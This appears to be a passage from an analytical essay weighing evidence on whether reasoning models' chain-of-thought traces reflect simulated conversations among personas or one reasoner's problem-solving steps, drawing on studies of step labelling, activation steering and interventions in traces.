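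Labels for steps can overlap, just as labels for conversation do. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) avoids this with a prompt that allows only one label per step. A step counts as verification only if it checks a result, and the change of course after a failed check counts as backtracking. A rule like this would have stopped the judge from counting each failed sum in the step-120 trace under several headings. But a single step can do several things at once, and the rule records only one of them.

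### Finding the steps without preset labels

A judge given a fixed list of labels can find only what is on the list. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to avoid this by taking the categories from the models' internal activity. They averaged the activity over each sentence of a trace and trained a sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences. The versions they selected had only 5 to 15 features. A language model read up to 200 example sentences for each feature and then gave the feature a name.

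The groupings seem stable. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder for one model from five random starting points, 93.3% of the features matched between runs. For the same model, 14 of 15 categories agreed with a human-written label.

The names are less neutral than the groupings, however, because the naming prompt called for each group's cognitive function. A group of fault-finding sentences could therefore be named "verification", but was unlikely to be named "a sceptical colleague". Kim and colleagues introduced the opposite slant in their prompt by instructing the judge to look for perspectives.

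The researchers then asked whether reasoning models learn new steps or only learn when to take steps that their base models already know. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activity selects a category, and the researchers add that category's direction to the base model. They scored the hybrid by how much of the accuracy gap it closed:

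$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, its reasoning version 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%. The hybrid therefore recovered about 94% of the gap. Averages over three mathematics benchmarks varied greatly with the kind of training:

| Reasoning models | Training | Average recovery |
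|---|---|---|
| Four Open-Reasoner-Zero models | Reinforcement learning alone | 76% |
| QwQ-32B | Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 20% |
| Four distilled DeepSeek-R1 models | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's traces | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, one of those four | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's traces | −3% |

The paper gives 11% for the distilled models, but that matches the average over only two of the three benchmarks.

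The result for reinforcement learning alone is the strongest support for the one-reasoner reading. A few step types, applied at the right moments to 5–12% of tokens, close most of the gap, and none of them has to represent a character. When the researchers chose the step type at random, recovery fell to 20–28% in the two models they tested.

The support is much weaker for the models in the "societies of thought" study. Recovery was low for QwQ-32B and absent for the model used in the steering experiment. Venhoff and colleagues think these models learned new or altered steps from the examples they imitated, but acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right directions. They did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself.

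Kim and colleagues write that social reasoning "emerges autonomously through RL" (reinforcement learning), not through human supervision or fine-tuning. But QwQ-32B learned from worked examples first, and DeepSeek-R1's training also combined supervised examples with reinforcement learning, as Venhoff and colleagues note in their steering paper. Either model could have picked up its conversational style from those examples. Only the small-model training experiment avoids this problem, because it began with a base model.

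The stronger version of the claim has spread anyway. The newsletter Import AI (2026) said that modelling of personas and discussion styles emerges from reinforcement learning and that the results don't show up in base models. The study's main comparison was with instruction-tuned models, not base models.

### One riddle, read both ways

Venhoff and colleagues print a labelled trace for a riddle about something that has cities without houses, forests without trees and rivers without water. The answer is a map. Gemini hasn't judged this trace, so the right-hand column below is a guess based on the wording of Kim and colleagues' prompts:

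| Words in the trace | Label as one reasoner's step | Probable label as conversation |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe it's a city without residential buildings, but that doesn't fit perfectly" | Example testing | Conflict of perspectives, perhaps between a proposer and a critic |
| "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that *displays* cities" | Backtracking | Perspective shift, with "Wait" as a cue for a new voice |
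| "Unless it's an area that used to be a forest" | Example testing | Perspective shift, perhaps with the proposer returning |
| "That might be a stretch, though" | Uncertainty estimation | Shows tension, perhaps with the critic returning |

Both sets of labels fit the traces, but they imply different patterns in the critic's later remarks. If the critic is a distinct voice, those remarks should share a character with its earlier ones. If one reasoner is checking its work, each objection should depend on what the problem requires at that point.

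Similarity between the objections isn't enough to show that a distinct critic is making them, because objections resemble one another whoever makes them. A better test would change the task partway through the trace. In the riddle, the objections are about the meanings of words; for example, a deforested area "wouldn't be called a forest anymore". If the model then had to solve an arithmetic problem in the same trace, a pedantic critic with a lasting character should still object to wording, whereas a reasoner who was only checking should move on to checking the arithmetic.

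A second difference is that steps in solving a problem have a natural order, while a group of characters could speak at any time. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had a language model label every paragraph of traces from four models with one of eight "personas". The personas correspond to stages in a well-known account of how people solve problems, and include an interpreter, an explorer, a solver, a verifier and an arbiter. The interpreter dominated the start of the traces and the arbiter dominated the end, with the explorer and solver in between.

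This pattern fits a single reasoner working through stages, but it arises partly because the personas were stages to begin with. Herrmann and colleagues say that their vocabulary doesn't imply separate agents or voices. Their study shows that the same labels can easily be read as either steps or characters.

The riddle also exposes a possible fault in the step labels. The labelled version contains three sentences missing from the response printed just above it, including the one about the former forest, and lacks a sentence in which the model applies the idea of a symbol to forests. Either the researchers printed two different runs, or GPT-4o rewrote the trace while labelling it. If GPT-4o rewrote it, some counts could include steps that the reasoning model never wrote. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes mislabelled passages, but they don't mention this discrepancy.

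### The authors' reply

Kim and colleagues decline to choose between a simulated group and a single mind simulating one. They argue that the distinction "becomes fundamentally unclear" if individual minds develop by simulating conversation. Their position is hard to refute because almost any evidence for a single reasoner would also fit a single mind that simulates a group.

The "societies of thought" study makes the testable claim that conversational structure supports the cognitive behaviours. It suggests that verification and backtracking "may be realized through the conversation of simulated personas". The main evidence is that steering the "Oh!" feature increased all four behaviours.

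The reverse comparison is missing. Someone could run it by adding the backtracking direction from Venhoff and colleagues' steering paper to the same model and counting the conversational behaviours. These would probably increase too, because "Wait, that can't be right" is an example of conflict in the study's prompt but could also be the start of backtracking. If each direction increased both sets of counts, there would be no reason to say that conversation supports checking rather than the other way round. *A Closer Look at the Societies of Thought Paper* also raises the possibility that some unknown internal process produces both the dialogue and the better reasoning.

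The essay also asks whether the traces resemble human conversation because conversation is a good way to reason or because the training data contain so much of it. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter model, suggests that the model learned some of its more colourful expressions from internet forums and people's unedited thoughts in its training data. These include "brain fart" when the model notices an error, "wing it" when it guesses and "nailed it" when it succeeds.

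They offer this as an untested hypothesis, but it shows why tone is poor evidence for a society. "Nailed it" would probably count as a positive role under Bales's scheme, even if the model had only learned that people write such things after solving a problem. The forum explanation also fits either reading, since forums contain both arguments and people thinking aloud.

### Do the words reflect the computation?

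Both readings assume that the written trace reveals something about how the model reaches its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. An unfaithful trace can still influence the answer, because the model generates each word based on the ones before it. There is better evidence that traces influence answers than that they are faithful.

Herrmann and colleagues tested description by comparing their paragraph labels with internal activity. For each persona, they found a direction by prompting the model to adopt the role and then to avoid it. They then ranked the eight personas by how strongly the activity during a paragraph pointed in each direction. A paragraph scored 1 if the persona named by the text label came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. Putting the personas in random order would give an average of 0.34 for every model. The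 other averages were:

| Model | Ranking by internal activity | Ranking by overall frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Internal activity predicted the persona better than chance, though only barely for the ordinary model. In two of the four models, it did not beat a fixed ranking that put the most common persona first. The researchers point out that one paragraph can mix several roles, which would lower the scores even if the labels were sensible.

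The solver and verifier directions were also among the closest pairs, with a distance of 0.25 on a scale where 0 means that two directions lie along the same line and 1 means that they are at right angles. This casts some doubt on a method that treats a calculator and a checker as separate voices. The persona directions were also only about as good as random directions at predicting whether an answer was correct. These results show that a plausible label for a passage can have little to do with what can be measured inside the model, but they don't directly test Kim and colleagues' voices, because the personas were fixed in advance and the models were different.

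Experiments that alter a trace partway through provide evidence for influence. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) used problems that nine reasoning models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, had all solved. At five points in each trace, the researchers made one of seven changes, such as inserting a wrong step, a false fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from the altered text eight times.

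The models nearly always recovered, usually after expressing doubt. When a paragraph about slavery interrupted a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to the number. An automatic classifier identified which of the 20 sentences after each change expressed doubt. On a test set of 400 sentences, its labels closely matched the majority label from four people (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. This share jumped after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

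We would expect a reasoner who notices a problem and deals with it to react briefly to something odd in the text. The timing doesn't exclude a critical voice, which could also speak up and then fall silent. But it does show that "wait" can be a response to a particular fault in the text, without expressing a rival point of view.

Paraphrasing the trace had the opposite effect. The researchers had Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, the ordinary model that Kim and colleagues compared with QwQ-32B, reword the trace so far without changing its content. The share of doubtful sentences fell to 6.8% in the paraphrased part and stayed low, at 7.6%, when the reasoning model resumed. Accuracy generally remained high, but this change lowered it more consistently than any other.

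The result gives some support to Kim and colleagues' view that the style of a trace affects the reasoning, because a reasoning model did worse when given the same content in an ordinary model's prose. But losing a habit of self-checking would have the same effect as losing a simulated conversation. The drop could also be due to length, since paraphrasing shortened the traces of seven of the nine models, by 44% for QwQ-32B. The other two wrote several times as much as before.

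Adding "Wait" by hand helped less than the paraphrasing result might suggest. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues placed the word directly after each change. When the change was an unrelated train of thought early in the trace, the share of problems that the models solved in most of their attempts rose by about 20 percentage points. When it was a wrong step at the same position, the share rose by only about 1 point. QwQ-32B recovered almost every time without the added word, and its average gain was never more than 0.3 points. The word seems to help models recover from digressions, but it isn't a general aid to reasoning.

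Much of the outcome also depends on something other than the written words. In another test, the researchers let one model continue a trace that another had begun. After writing the first 30% of the trace, QwQ-32B solved 99.3% of the problems when it continued the trace itself, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model continuing from the same point solved only 67.1%. The small model solved 65.3% when it started from its own opening, so most of QwQ-32B's advantage didn't pass to the other model through the text.

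These altered traces could also be used to test the voice-detection method. In one version, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct wrote a single correct step in the middle of another model's trace, so the text has two authors and the boundaries between them are known. Someone could give such traces to Gemini with the original voice prompt and see whether it assigns the inserted step to a separate voice. If Gemini put the boundary at the following "Wait" instead, it would be detecting the reaction to the step, not the change of author.
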